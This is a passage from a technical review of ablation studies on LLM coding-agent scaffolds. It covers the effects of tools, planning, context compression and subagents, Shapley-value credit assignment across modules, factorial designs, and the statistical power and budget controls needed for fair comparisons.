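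Both effects could have the same cause, with the list prompting the model to continue while items are open and to stop once all are ticked off. But the planning module also includes instructions and reminders. A plain rule about when to stop might work just as well, but the study did not test one.

The choice of tools changed how the agents wrote code. With only a shell, the largest Nemotron did more with each command. Its largest edit in a SWE-bench task had a median length of 54 lines, up from 18, and it returned to already edited files 1.5 times per task, down from 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, its median run fell from 47 actions to 31, and the share of actions that wrote code rose from 16% to 27%. All four models returned to edited files less often, but the other three did not make clearly larger edits.

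The smallest Nemotron failed for a different reason. It kept requesting tools that the scaffold no longer offered, and these requests ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. Its low score therefore reflects what it learned in training as well as the usefulness of the tools. On SWE-bench, Mistral ended 32.8% of its shell-only runs without editing any code, compared with 1.2% when it had all the tools.

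Removing the tools also removed a check for coding errors that ran automatically after each edit to a Python file. In SWE-agent, removing only a similar check lowered the score by 3 points. Part of the loss for the smallest Nemotron and Mistral may therefore come from losing this check rather than the tools themselves.

### Adding modules to a minimal agent

Hu and colleagues measured how each of their modules affects mini-SWE-agent's score on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, the agent must rebuild a program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. The solution may need tens of thousands of lines of code. The table gives mini-SWE-agent's original score and the change from each addition.

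| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (mini-SWE-agent) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Four file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| To-do list | small gain | small gain |
| Skills | gain | larger gain |
| General subagents | loss | loss |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | -4.86 | -3.85 |
| Everything together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The two kinds of subagent differ only in the jobs they do, so comparing them works like a substitution ablation. The general subagents cover the usual stages of software development, such as analysing requirements, designing the program and writing tests. The task-specific subagents study the original program's behaviour, compare its output with the new version's, and review the result before submission. Since the general subagents lowered the score, the benefit must come from the choice of jobs and not from delegation itself.

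The jobs address a weakness that Hu and colleagues found when they read the minimal agent's failed runs. In some runs, the agent tried the original program repeatedly without covering its main functions, while in others it tried the program a few times and started writing. When rebuilding jq, a program that processes data files, the minimal agent ran 133 trials of the original and passed 24.7% of the tests, while the agent with every module ran 43 trials and passed 68.2%. For calcurse, a calendar program, the minimal agent ran three trials and passed 61.7%, while the full agent ran 45 and passed 75.2%.

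The full agent scored higher than any version with a single addition, but its total gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains from the file tools and the task-specific subagents. It also includes compression and general subagents, each of which lowered the score when added alone. Hu and colleagues never removed a module from the full agent, so their results don't show whether it would score higher without those two.

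### Why the two studies disagree

Context management raised success rates in Fan and colleagues' study but lowered scores in Hu and colleagues' study. Hu's team suggests that an agent rebuilding a program has to remember detailed requirements over a long run, and that compression removed some of them.

The size of the window probably matters too. Hu and colleagues limited the history to 350,000 tokens. Without compression, the agent with Qwen processed about 4.0 million prompt tokens over 104 steps, or roughly 38,000 per step, and the agent with DeepSeek averaged about 71,000 per step. A typical run was therefore well below the limit, so there were few crashes for compression to prevent. Compression could still do harm, because the module also moves very long tool outputs to files and leaves only a short preview in the prompt. This fits the results from MemoryArena, where replacing the full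 history helped most when the history was very long.

The two kinds of context management also had opposite effects on the length of a run. With compression on ProgramBench, Qwen took 41% fewer steps and wrote 43% less text, while DeepSeek took 62% fewer steps and wrote 63% less text. The agents may have stopped early because they had lost track of what was left to build. This would fit the lower scores, but the experiment does not test it.

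In the planning studies, a to-do list did little to help strong models succeed, but its effect on resource use varied. Hu and colleagues' agents took almost the same number of steps with a list as without one, though Qwen processed 21% more prompt tokens. The results may differ because these agents could ignore the list, while Fan and colleagues' instructions required a plan for all but the simplest tasks.

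The largest Nemotron did better without dedicated tools, while Qwen and DeepSeek did better with them. The tasks may explain this, since rebuilding a program means creating and revising many files, while a typical SWE-bench repair changes only a few. The tools module on ProgramBench also changed how the model formatted its action requests. Separating these explanations would require running the same models on both benchmarks with the same set of tools.

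### Restricting the agent to one code tool

Commercial coding agents come with many overlapping tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, tested how many of these Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex need. They ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each in three versions:

- The default version has all the usual tools.
- The second version has a shell and tools for reading and searching, but no dedicated editor.
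- The third has a single tool, execute_code, which runs Python and shell commands in a session that remembers earlier results.

The agents made three attempts at each of 93 computing tasks, such as processing data, and 100 repairs from SWE-bench. The next table compares the agent version that had only execute_code with the cheaper of the other two versions.

| Agent and tasks | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
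|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computing | 0.0 | -24.6% |
| Codex, computing | +2.5 | -6.7% |
| Claude Code, repairs | -1.7 | +14.4% |
| Codex, repairs | +0.3 | -19.9% |

No change in pass rate was statistically significant, and neither were the two smaller changes in cost. Most tasks were also insensitive to the choice of tools, with 74% to 95% having the same outcome in all nine runs, depending on the agent and the type of task. These include tasks that no version solved.

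Codex saved money on repairs by combining several operations in one script. It made 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, with about the same number of calls to the model. The scripts also printed less, with a 99th-percentile output length of about 17,000 characters, compared with 40,000 for the default tools. Removing only the editor instead raised the cost by 4.8%.

When restricted to execute_code, Claude Code had to write a script for every edit, and its output on repairs grew by 40%. The increase was larger when the edits required more text. Most of the extra cost came from failed runs. On the 49 repairs that all three versions usually solved, the restriction raised the cost by only 4.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

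Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that the choice of tools affects how an agent reaches the answer and at what cost, but not whether it finds the answer. This applies to the two models they tested, but Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench when Fan and colleagues left it with only a shell. All three versions in Yang, Yu and Desell's experiment could run any command, so the experiment changed the form of the tools but not what the agent could do with them. The Codex results are weaker still because Codex has no setting that turns off its editor, so the researchers told the model not to use it. According to the records, it almost always complied.

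### Modules written as instructions

Some modules change the agent's working procedure but not its tools. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) wrote such modules as plain text that a model interprets, which makes them easy to add and remove. In the paper's March 2026 version, they added six modules one at a time to Codex with GPT-5.4 and tested each on 125 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

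The basic agent solved 75.2% of the tasks. A module called self-evolution raised the score the most, to 80.0%. It has the agent make an ordinary attempt, check it against a clear criterion, and try again only if there are signs of failure, which resembles Reflexion's loop. Saving the state of the work in files raised the score to 76.8%. Adding a separate verifier lowered it to 74.4%, and generating several candidate solutions lowered it to 72.8%.

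These differences are small. Self-evolution solved six more tasks than the basic agent, and the search over several candidates solved three fewer. On 36 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, adding self-evolution gained only one task, and adding the verifier lost three. Pan and colleagues attribute the verifier's poor results to a difference between its standards and the benchmark's, which means it can accept a repair that the benchmark rejects. FeatureArc found the same problem with tests that agents write for themselves.

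Extra procedure also made the agent do much more work. One complete set of instructions had it explore several solutions and compare them through subagents. It made 643 tool calls per task and solved 74.4% of tasks with these instructions, compared with 51 calls and 75.2% without them. Later sections discuss the cost of whole scaffolds (see "Sample size, budgets and other conditions of a fair ablation").

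### What a shell can replace

Reading a file, searching its text, finding files by name and creating new ones have direct equivalents in the shell. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that editing is the exception. An editing tool replaces an exact piece of text and may check the result, which is harder to express as a command. The ablations support this distinction, since removing the editor caused the largest loss in SWE-agent and made Claude Code write much more text. Strong models can usually manage without an editor, but weaker ones may fail.

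The shell can also substitute for some of the other modules. An agent can keep a to-do list in a file, and it can reread a file instead of recalling an old output. But the model has to initiate these steps, whereas a scaffold can automatically display the list on every turn and check every edit.

Shell commands can't shorten the agent's history, because they can't remove text from the next prompt. mini-SWE-agent doesn't shorten its history, which works as long as the whole run fits in the context window. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 8.7% of the SWE-bench runs without context management overflowed even a window of 128,000 tokens.

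## When modules interact: factorial designs and Shapley values

Most of the coding-agent studies changed one part of the scaffold at a time. Because a module's effect can depend on the others, these experiments cannot show how to divide an agent's total gain among its modules. Reflexion's ablation on Rust problems involves only two modules, self-written tests and written reflection, so the arithmetic is easy to work through.

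### Dividing the credit in Reflexion

In the notation of the first section, the four scores that Shinn and colleagues reported are:

- v(neither) = 0.60
- v(reflection) = 0.52
- v(tests) = 0.60
- v(both) = 0.68

Together, the two modules raised the score by 0.08, or four of the 50 problems. Removing one module at a time from the full agent gives the leave-one-out effects:

- Tests: 0.68 - 0.52 = 0.16
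- Reflection: 0.68 - 0.60 = 0.08

The losses from the two ablations add up to 0.24, three times the total gain of 0.08. Neither module improved on the base model by itself, so removing either one loses the whole gain, and the sum counts it twice. Removing the tests loses another 0.08 because an agent that reflects without tests does worse than the base model.

Adding one module at a time to the base model gives a very different picture:

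- Tests: 0.60 - 0.60 = 0
- Reflection: 0.52 - 0.60 = -0.08

A developer who tried each module separately would have rejected both. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect gives an interaction of 0.08 - (0 - 0.08) = 0.16. The interaction arises only when both modules are present, so no experiment can assign it to one of them, and dividing it between them requires a rule.

### The Shapley value

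The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed such a rule in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to an agent, it works as follows. Build the agent one module at a time, and record how much the score changes when each module goes in. Do this for every possible order, and average each module's changes. For an agent with n modules, the value of module i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n - |S| - 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]

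The sum runs over every set S of modules that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of modules in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the modules before i and (n - |S| - 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders.

Reflexion has two modules, so S is either empty or contains the other module, and the first bracket is 1/2 in both cases:

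- Tests: 1/2 × (0.60 - 0.60) + 1/2 × (0.68 - 0.52) = 0 + 0.08 = 0.08
- Reflection: 1/2 × (0.52 - 0.60) + 1/2 × (0.68 - 0.60) = -0.04 + 0.04 = 0

The two values now add up to the total gain of 0.08. With two modules, the rule gives each its add-one-in effect plus half of the interaction.

By this calculation the tests get all the credit, and reflection gets zero because its effects cancel out. With reflection, the agent solved four fewer problems when it had no tests and four more when it had them. A module that never changes the score in any combination would also get zero, so the Shapley value alone can't distinguish the two cases. A value of zero also doesn't make a module safe to delete, since deleting reflection from the full agent lowers the score from 0.68 to 0.60. This leave-one-out effect of 0.08 is more useful to a developer whose agent already runs tests, because the Shapley value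 gives equal weight to an agent that reflects without tests, which nobody would choose to run. Whether a difference of four problems is reliable is a separate question (see "Sample size, budgets and other conditions of a fair ablation").

A Shapley value also depends on what v measures. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the formula to an agent's tools, but its v is the similarity between the agent's response with some of the tools and its response with all of them. A tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer can then have a high Shapley value, because removing it changes the response.

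### Tools that overlap

Reflexion's modules depended on each other, but Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, found the opposite pattern in an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent translated 400 graduate-level theorems from English into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and had up to three kinds of tool. The compiler reports errors in a draft, search looks up names and definitions in Lean's library, and drafting gets a first version from a small model trained for the task. The table gives the percentage of translations that compiled and that two AI judges both accepted as faithful.

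| Other tools | Without compiler | With compiler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75 | 61.25 |
| Drafting | 24.50 | 58.75 |
| Search | 33.00 | 62.00 |
| Drafting and search | 36.00 | 60.50 |

All three tools together raised the score by 40.75 points. The leave-one-out effects are 24.5 for the compiler, 1.75 for search and -1.5 for drafting, which sum to only 24.75. The add-one-in effects sum to 59.5. Search added 13.25 points by itself but almost nothing once the compiler was available, probably because the compiler's error messages already reveal a wrong name. The Shapley values are 32.5 for the compiler, 7.0 for search and 1.2 for drafting.

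Zhang and colleagues instead report main effects of 32.3, 6.8 and 0.9. A main effect averages a module's contribution equally over all combinations of the other modules. The Shapley value gives equal weight to each size of combination, so a module's contribution to the bare agent or to the nearly full agent counts for more. With two modules the measures are identical, but with three or more only the Shapley values are certain to add up to the total gain.

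The experiment's baseline is flawed because the version with no tools made a single call to the model, while every other version ran in a loop of up to 24 steps. Each add-one-in effect therefore includes any effect of the loop itself. The scores also leave out a benefit of search. When the agent had the compiler, adding search barely changed accuracy but reduced compiler calls by 27% to 30%.

### Five modules in 32 combinations

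Liu's May 2026 factorial experiment mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and GSM8K. The table gives the Shapley values, measured in F1 score for HotpotQA and accuracy for GSM8K, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Module | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
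| Memory | -0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | -0.029 | -0.057 |

On HotpotQA, the agent with only tools did best. Liu repeated the most important comparisons with ten random seeds. The tools-only agent averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the agent with all five modules, and scored higher on eight of the ten seeds. On GSM8K, the best combination was tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, with an accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.24 for all five modules and 0.22 for tools alone.

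A standard ablation would have missed the problem with planning, because removing planning from the full agent raised the HotpotQA score by only 0.003. But adding planning lowered the score in 15 of Liu's 16 combinations of the other modules, and the average loss was much larger than 0.003.

Liu calls this pattern cross-component interference and recommends testing smaller agents before assuming that more modules are better. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment supports a narrower claim than the paper's title, *More Is Not Always Better*, suggests, because the modules were unusually simple. Memory was an instruction of about 300 characters to keep track of confirmed facts and missing information, with no store or retrieval. Planning was a similar instruction to think about what to look up next. Nothing in the design resembles Voyager's library of programs or a to-do list that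 the scaffold displays on every turn.

The runs were also short, and four steps leave little time for a plan or notes to help. The limit of 256 tokens per step may have caused some of the interference, since an agent that has to write a plan, a list of evidence and a self-evaluation could run out of space before it names an action. Liu acknowledges that longer tasks may give different results.

### The missing command for submitting an answer

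The tools module contained commands to search, look up a keyword and submit the final answer, so removing it also removed the command for answering. The 16 agents without tools averaged 0.043, compared with 0.204 for the 16 with them. Some of that gap comes from the lost answer command, so the value of +0.177 overstates what searching contributed.

The flaw could also have distorted the other values, because half of the combinations behind each one could hardly score at all. Liu's published scores make it possible to check. Using only the 16 agents with tools, the HotpotQA values become:

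- Step-by-step reasoning: +0.012
- Reflection: -0.007
- Planning: -0.035
- Memory: -0.044

Planning and memory still come out negative, and memory more so than before. The missing command therefore doesn't explain the interference.

Chance explains more of the apparent interference. All 32 scores come from one seed, on which tools alone scored 0.284, well above the ten-seed average of 0.233. This made any module added to tools look worse. Adding memory to tools lowered the score by 0.104 on that seed, but by only 0.006 over ten seeds. For planning, the loss shrank from 0.080 to 0.011. Still, all ten larger agents that Liu retested over ten seeds scored below tools alone, and six of the differences were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. Interference was probably real for this model, but the single-seed Shapley values are a poor guide to its size.

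Liu also stresses that in every setting, at least one smaller agent matched or beat the full one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the full agent would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting the highest score even if all 32 combinations were equally good. The ten-seed comparison is more convincing because it retests one particular pair of agents.

### Longer prompts or conflicting instructions

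To check whether longer prompts alone lower the score, Liu replaced modules with meaningless padding of the same length. Agents with two real modules scored 0.198, while those with equivalent padding scored 0.031. With four modules, the scores were 0.177 for real modules and 0.024 for padding. Liu concludes that the content of the modules matters, not their length.

However, the padded agents scored about as low as agents without tools. The padding seems to have replaced the tools as well as the other modules. If so, the control mostly shows that an agent needs its tools. A control for length should keep the tools and replace only the other modules with padding. If the score still fell from 0.233 to about 0.177, length alone could explain the interference.

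*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) used a sounder control for a planning module. Its agents handled simulated customer requests for an online retailer. Some received a plan written in advance for the task, and others received the same number of shuffled words from the retailer's policy. Both groups kept their tools. Agents with a real plan succeeded 7.2 percentage points more often (90% interval 1.2 to 13.4). Agents with shuffled text succeeded 1.9 points more often than agents with no added text, so there was no sign that length itself did harm. The plans came from outside the agent, so the experiment measures the benefit of being given a good plan, not of being told to make one.

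### Do the effects add up?

Liu draws two conclusions about how the modules interact, and they are hard to reconcile. The first is that the modules' effects are mostly additive. A model that assigns each module a fixed gain or loss explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Adding a term for every pair of modules improves the fit slightly but worsens predictions for left-out combinations. Liu infers that developers can assess modules independently.

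Second, a module's effect can change sign. Adding step-by-step reasoning to tools lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. Liu infers from such cases that no ranking of modules by quality can be reliable in general.

The additive model fits well mostly because of one module, tools, which includes the command for submitting an answer. Whether an agent has tools explains 86% of the variation by itself. The fixed effects of planning, memory, reasoning and reflection explain only about two-fifths of the rest. The good fit is therefore little evidence that these four modules act independently of one another.

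The evidence for sign changes is also weak. Liu made 325 comparisons of a module's effect in smaller and larger agents, and found a larger effect in the larger agent 56% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 50%, which is within the margin of error. None of the 20 largest cases is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the example above, the agent with planning, tools, reasoning and reflection scored 0.254 on the first seed but averaged 0.170 over ten. The agent without step-by-step reasoning had scored 0.160, so most of the apparent gain may have been due to chance.

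The published GSM8K scores conflict with one of Liu's practical warnings. Liu writes that a developer who starts with tools and adds one module at a time would stop immediately, because every addition lowers accuracy. But adding reflection raised accuracy from 0.22 to 0.33, and then adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.43, the best result, so this procedure would have worked on GSM8K.

### Interference in larger models

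The extra modules reduced performance less in stronger models. The table compares tools alone with all five modules on HotpotQA. The Llama 8B figures are averages over ten seeds, and the others come from a single seed.

| Model | Tools only | All five modules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| Llama 70B | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.396 | 0.398 |

For Llama 70B, Liu reports a remaining gap of 19% between the full agent and the best of the other 31 combinations, tools plus reflection, which scored 0.441. The gap is not statistically significant. Planning's Shapley value for this model, calculated from the published scores, is -0.023, close to the value for the 8B model.

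Liu suggests that stronger models can handle redundant instructions without performing worse. This is plausible and fits the evidence that newer models plan and reflect unprompted. But something common to all the versions, such as the four-step limit, may also have held Haiku's scores near 0.40. In that case, neither helpful nor harmful modules would have changed the scores much.

### Interactions between versions of a module

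A factorial design can also vary which version of a module the agent has. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined several kinds of memory with several ways of reasoning in agents for DeliveryBench, the simulated delivery business. With GPT-5 mini, replacing a basic memory with MemoryBank raised hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67 for a ReAct agent and from 6.18 to 26.78 for an agent that wrote a plan first. The pattern was weaker and less consistent for an agent that only reasoned step by step. Chen and colleagues conclude that a memory helps when its contents suit the reasoning that uses them. An ablation that tested MemoryBank with only one kind of reasoning could therefore have found a large or small benefit, depending on the kind chosen.

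### CapaBench and the value of a better model

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values in the CapaBench benchmark. Its agent has four modules, for planning, reasoning, action and reflection, and each is a separate call to a language model. Llama3-8B runs all four in the baseline. The researchers test all 2^4 = 16 combinations of modules run by Llama3-8B and modules run by a stronger model. The tasks include shopping, mathematics, formal proofs and operating system commands.

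With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 18.0% to 83.4%. The Shapley values divide this gain of 65.4 points as follows, apart from rounding:

- Planning: 3.8
- Reasoning: 13.1
- Action: 44.2
- Reflection: 4.2

On the operating-system tasks, reasoning accounted for 45.8 points of a 59.8-point gain and action for only 7.1.

CapaBench's Shapley values measure something different from Liu's. Liu's value for reflection estimates what an agent gains from having a reflection module. In CapaBench the agent always has one, and the value estimates what it gains when Claude writes the reflections instead of Llama. A value near zero could mean that reflection is useless for the task, that Llama's reflections are already good enough, or that the other modules don't use better ones. CapaBench's values for reflection are small for nearly every model and task,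 but they don't show that an agent could do without reflection.

The results also depend on the baseline model. On the algebra problems, having Claude do only the planning lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, while having it do both planning and action raised the rate to 63.2%, perhaps because the baseline model couldn't carry out the better plan. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the baseline by replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of tasks. For reasoning, 92% of the pairs of tested models kept the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, not much better than the 50% expected from chance.

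Yang and colleagues also propose using Shapley values to build better agents, by choosing the model with the highest value for each module. These combinations beat every single-model agent on four of the seven task types and tied with Claude on two. In mathematics, the combination scored 83.8%, while Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules scored 86.6%. Each Shapley value is an average over agents in which Llama often ran the other modules, so it may not predict how a model will perform when strong models run the other three.

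### The cost of testing every combination

Each additional module doubles the number of combinations. Liu's five modules required 32 agents, but the twelve modules in Hu and colleagues' scheme would require 4,096. Testing each agent once on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would take about two million runs. At $2.33 per run, the average for Fan and colleagues' full agent with the largest Nemotron model, they would cost almost $5 million.

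A fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to study an agent that writes input files for a geology simulator. They added four parts to Claude Code: a search tool for the documentation, a sheet of notes, a tool for checking files, and a rule that prevents the agent from finishing with an invalid file. Of the 16 possible combinations, they tested the eight with none, two or all four of the parts. Each part is present in half of these eight, and each pair of parts appears equally often in all four on/off arrangements.

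This design keeps the main effects separate from the interactions between pairs. Average quality was 0.880 for the four versions with the search tool and 0.917 for the four without it, a main effect of -0.037. The other three main effects were no larger than 0.011. Half the runs were therefore enough to identify the search tool as the part most likely to do harm on these tasks. But the design cannot distinguish an interaction between the search tool and the notes, for example, from one between the checking tool and the finishing rule. It also includes no agent with exactly one or three parts, so it cannot provide leave-one-out effects, add-one-in effects or exact Shapley values.

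An experimenter can also estimate Shapley values by drawing a few random orders of the modules and adding the modules one at a time in each order. With twelve modules, each order produces 13 agents, but the bare agent and the full one are the same every time. Twenty orders need at most 222 different agents instead of all 4,096.

In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate Shapley values for the individual steps of a skill, or written procedure, with less computation. To get exact values for comparison, they first tested every combination of steps in three skills with 9, 10 and 11 steps, which required 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions. Removing one step at a time gave many steps the same score, but their Shapley values differed. The steps with the highest values were instructions for a particular condition, such as when to move a delayed job to another machine.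 Some background explanations had values near or below zero.

Deleting the steps with the highest Shapley values lowered success faster than deleting those that other methods ranked highest. This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers measured the decline with the same scores they had used to calculate the Shapley values. Each version also attempted only three tasks, so its success rate could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

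Their sampling method first tests the empty skill, the full skill, each step alone and each version with one step missing. It then favours versions that differ by one step from many already tested, since each new test then provides several comparisons. In a skill with ten steps, 99 versions yielded 206 comparisons, against 130 from random orders of the steps. Later tests concentrate on steps whose effects still vary widely. The limit on versions tested was three times the square of the number of steps, which was between 18% and 47% of all versions for the three skills. Within that limit, the estimates were closer to the exact values than those from other sampling methods. But sampling more heavily where effects vary can bias the estimates, so Liu and colleagues recommend them for ranking steps, not as precise values.

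Many purposes don't require a full factorial design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a series of comparisons that each change one factor will usually find the first claim that lacks support, and that factorial designs are worth running when the budget allows. Reflexion's scores suggest that the comparisons should start from both the bare agent and the full agent. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026) describes an experiment that added parts to a basic business agent and separately removed parts from the complete one, with 120 cases in each study. For twelve modules, testing the bare agent, the full agent, every single addition and every single removal takes 26 agents. If the effect of adding a module to the bare agent differs from the effect of removing it from the full agent by more than chance would explain, the module interacts with at least one other, and the experimenter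 can use the remaining budget to find out which.

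## Sample size, budgets and other conditions of a fair ablation

The Shapley values for Reflexion's tests and written reflection depend on differences of four problems out of 50. Before dividing the credit for such a gain, a reader needs to know whether it would appear again in a second experiment and whether the two versions of the agent differed only in the module being tested.

### Four problems out of 50

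The full Reflexion agent solved 34 of the 50 Rust problems (0.68), and the version without written reflection solved 30 (0.60). If each version had attempted its own random sample of 50 problems, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50) ≈ 0.096

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 0.08 ± 0.19, or a range from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 27.

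Because both versions attempted the same problems, a paired test is more suitable. It counts only the problems that one version solved and the other failed. Shinn and colleagues give only the totals, so the number of these disagreements is unknown. The best case for reflection is exactly four, all in favour of the full agent. If reflection made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125. Even this best case misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The smallest result that would have met it is six disagreements, all in favour of the full agent.

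The experiment was too small to show whether reflection helps. If each version is tested on a separate sample, detecting a true difference between 0.60 and 0.68 in 80% of experiments (80% "power") takes about 560 problems per version. If both are tested on the same problems, the number depends on how often only one version solves a problem. If that happens on 20% of problems, about 240 are enough, but HumanEval has only 164.

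The next table gives the smallest true difference, in percentage points, that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting when the weaker version solves 60% of the tasks.

| Tasks per version | Separate samples | Same tasks, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.8 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 18.2 | 12.4 |
| 500 | 8.5 | 5.6 |

Testing more modules raises the chance that a useless one will appear to matter. If an experimenter removes six useless modules in turn and tests each at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 26%, assuming the tests are independent. A correction for multiple tests reduces this chance by lowering the threshold.

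### Repeated runs and clustering by task

An agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, even with identical settings. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models with two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. Within each combination, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A temperature of zero should in theory make the output repeatable, but scores varied about as much there as at the higher temperature.

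Small differences early in a run can decide the outcome. In two runs at temperature zero on the same change to Django, a web framework, Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. It continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole folder and solved the task. Removing a module usually changes the prompt, so an ablated run can diverge in the same way even if the module's content is irrelevant.

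An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that the overall score of one GLM-5.1 agent had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five runs, but 16 of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. On one expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work with business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. One run of each version is therefore weak evidence that an agent can solve particular tasks only with the module.

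Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation in their data, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs of each agent on all 500 tasks. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36.

These figures treat the 500 tasks as fixed, so they apply to comparing agents on those tasks, not on similar ones. If the comparison is meant to extend to similar tasks, more runs cannot fully replace more tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, tested three models with three scaffolds each and found that the task explained 32% of the variation in success. If that share applied to repeated runs of one agent, ten runs on each of 50 tasks would measure its score about as precisely as 129 independent runs, not 500.

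Statisticians call this clustering. A simple way to handle it is to average each version's runs on each task, subtract one version's average from the other's, and calculate the confidence interval from the 50 differences. The subtraction also removes differences in difficulty between tasks, so paired designs need fewer tasks.

Repeated runs can also reveal effects that don't change the average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p - 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Two agents could both average 50%, one by solving the same half of the tasks every time and the other by solving every task on half its runs. A module that turned the second agent into the first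 would raise consistency from 0 to 1 without changing the average. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

### Giving the plain agent the same budget

Even a precisely measured difference in scores may be attributed to the wrong cause. Written lessons, extra attempts and longer reasoning all use tokens, and more tokens can raise a score regardless of the module's design. A module that uses extra tokens therefore has to outperform a plain agent given the same number. A common baseline is to have the model answer the question several times independently and take the most common answer.

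In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) compared voting over independent answers with Reflexion, Self-Refine and five other methods on two sets of 150 maths questions. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each question, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers and used random subsets of them to estimate the accuracy of voting for any token budget. Mirzaei could then compare each method with a vote that used the same number of generated tokens.

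No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Methods in which the model inspects its own output were reliably worse in ten, although only two of these differences remained significant after correction for 36 tests. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below voting. Counting only generated tokens probably favours these methods, because it leaves out the earlier drafts they reread.

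One comparison keeps the budget almost exactly equal. The model wrote eight answers, and then either the model chose the best one or the scaffold selected the most common one. With the smallest model, selecting the most common answer scored 8.0 points higher on one benchmark and 11.3 points higher on the other. With the largest model, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

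The standard version of Reflexion never reflected with the smallest model. It retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong, and this model labeled every answer correct. An ablation would have compared two nearly identical agents and found that reflection had no effect. Experimenters therefore need to count how often a module runs.

Mirzaei's results do not contradict Reflexion's gains on programming. The models Mirzaei tested received no outside feedback, and voting works best when answers are short enough to match exactly, which two correct programs rarely do.

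Exact matching of budgets is often impossible, but a one-sided comparison can be enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, sets out a rule for systems in which several agents exchange messages, and it also works for modules. Suppose an agent with reflection uses 10,000 tokens per task:

- If it beats a plain agent that uses 12,000, the gain over that agent cannot come from a larger token budget.
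- If it does no better than a plain agent that uses 8,000, reflection is not worth its tokens.
- If it beats a plain agent that uses 2,000, the extra tokens could explain the gain.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 cases in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the gain vanished or became a loss when the model could sample several answers.

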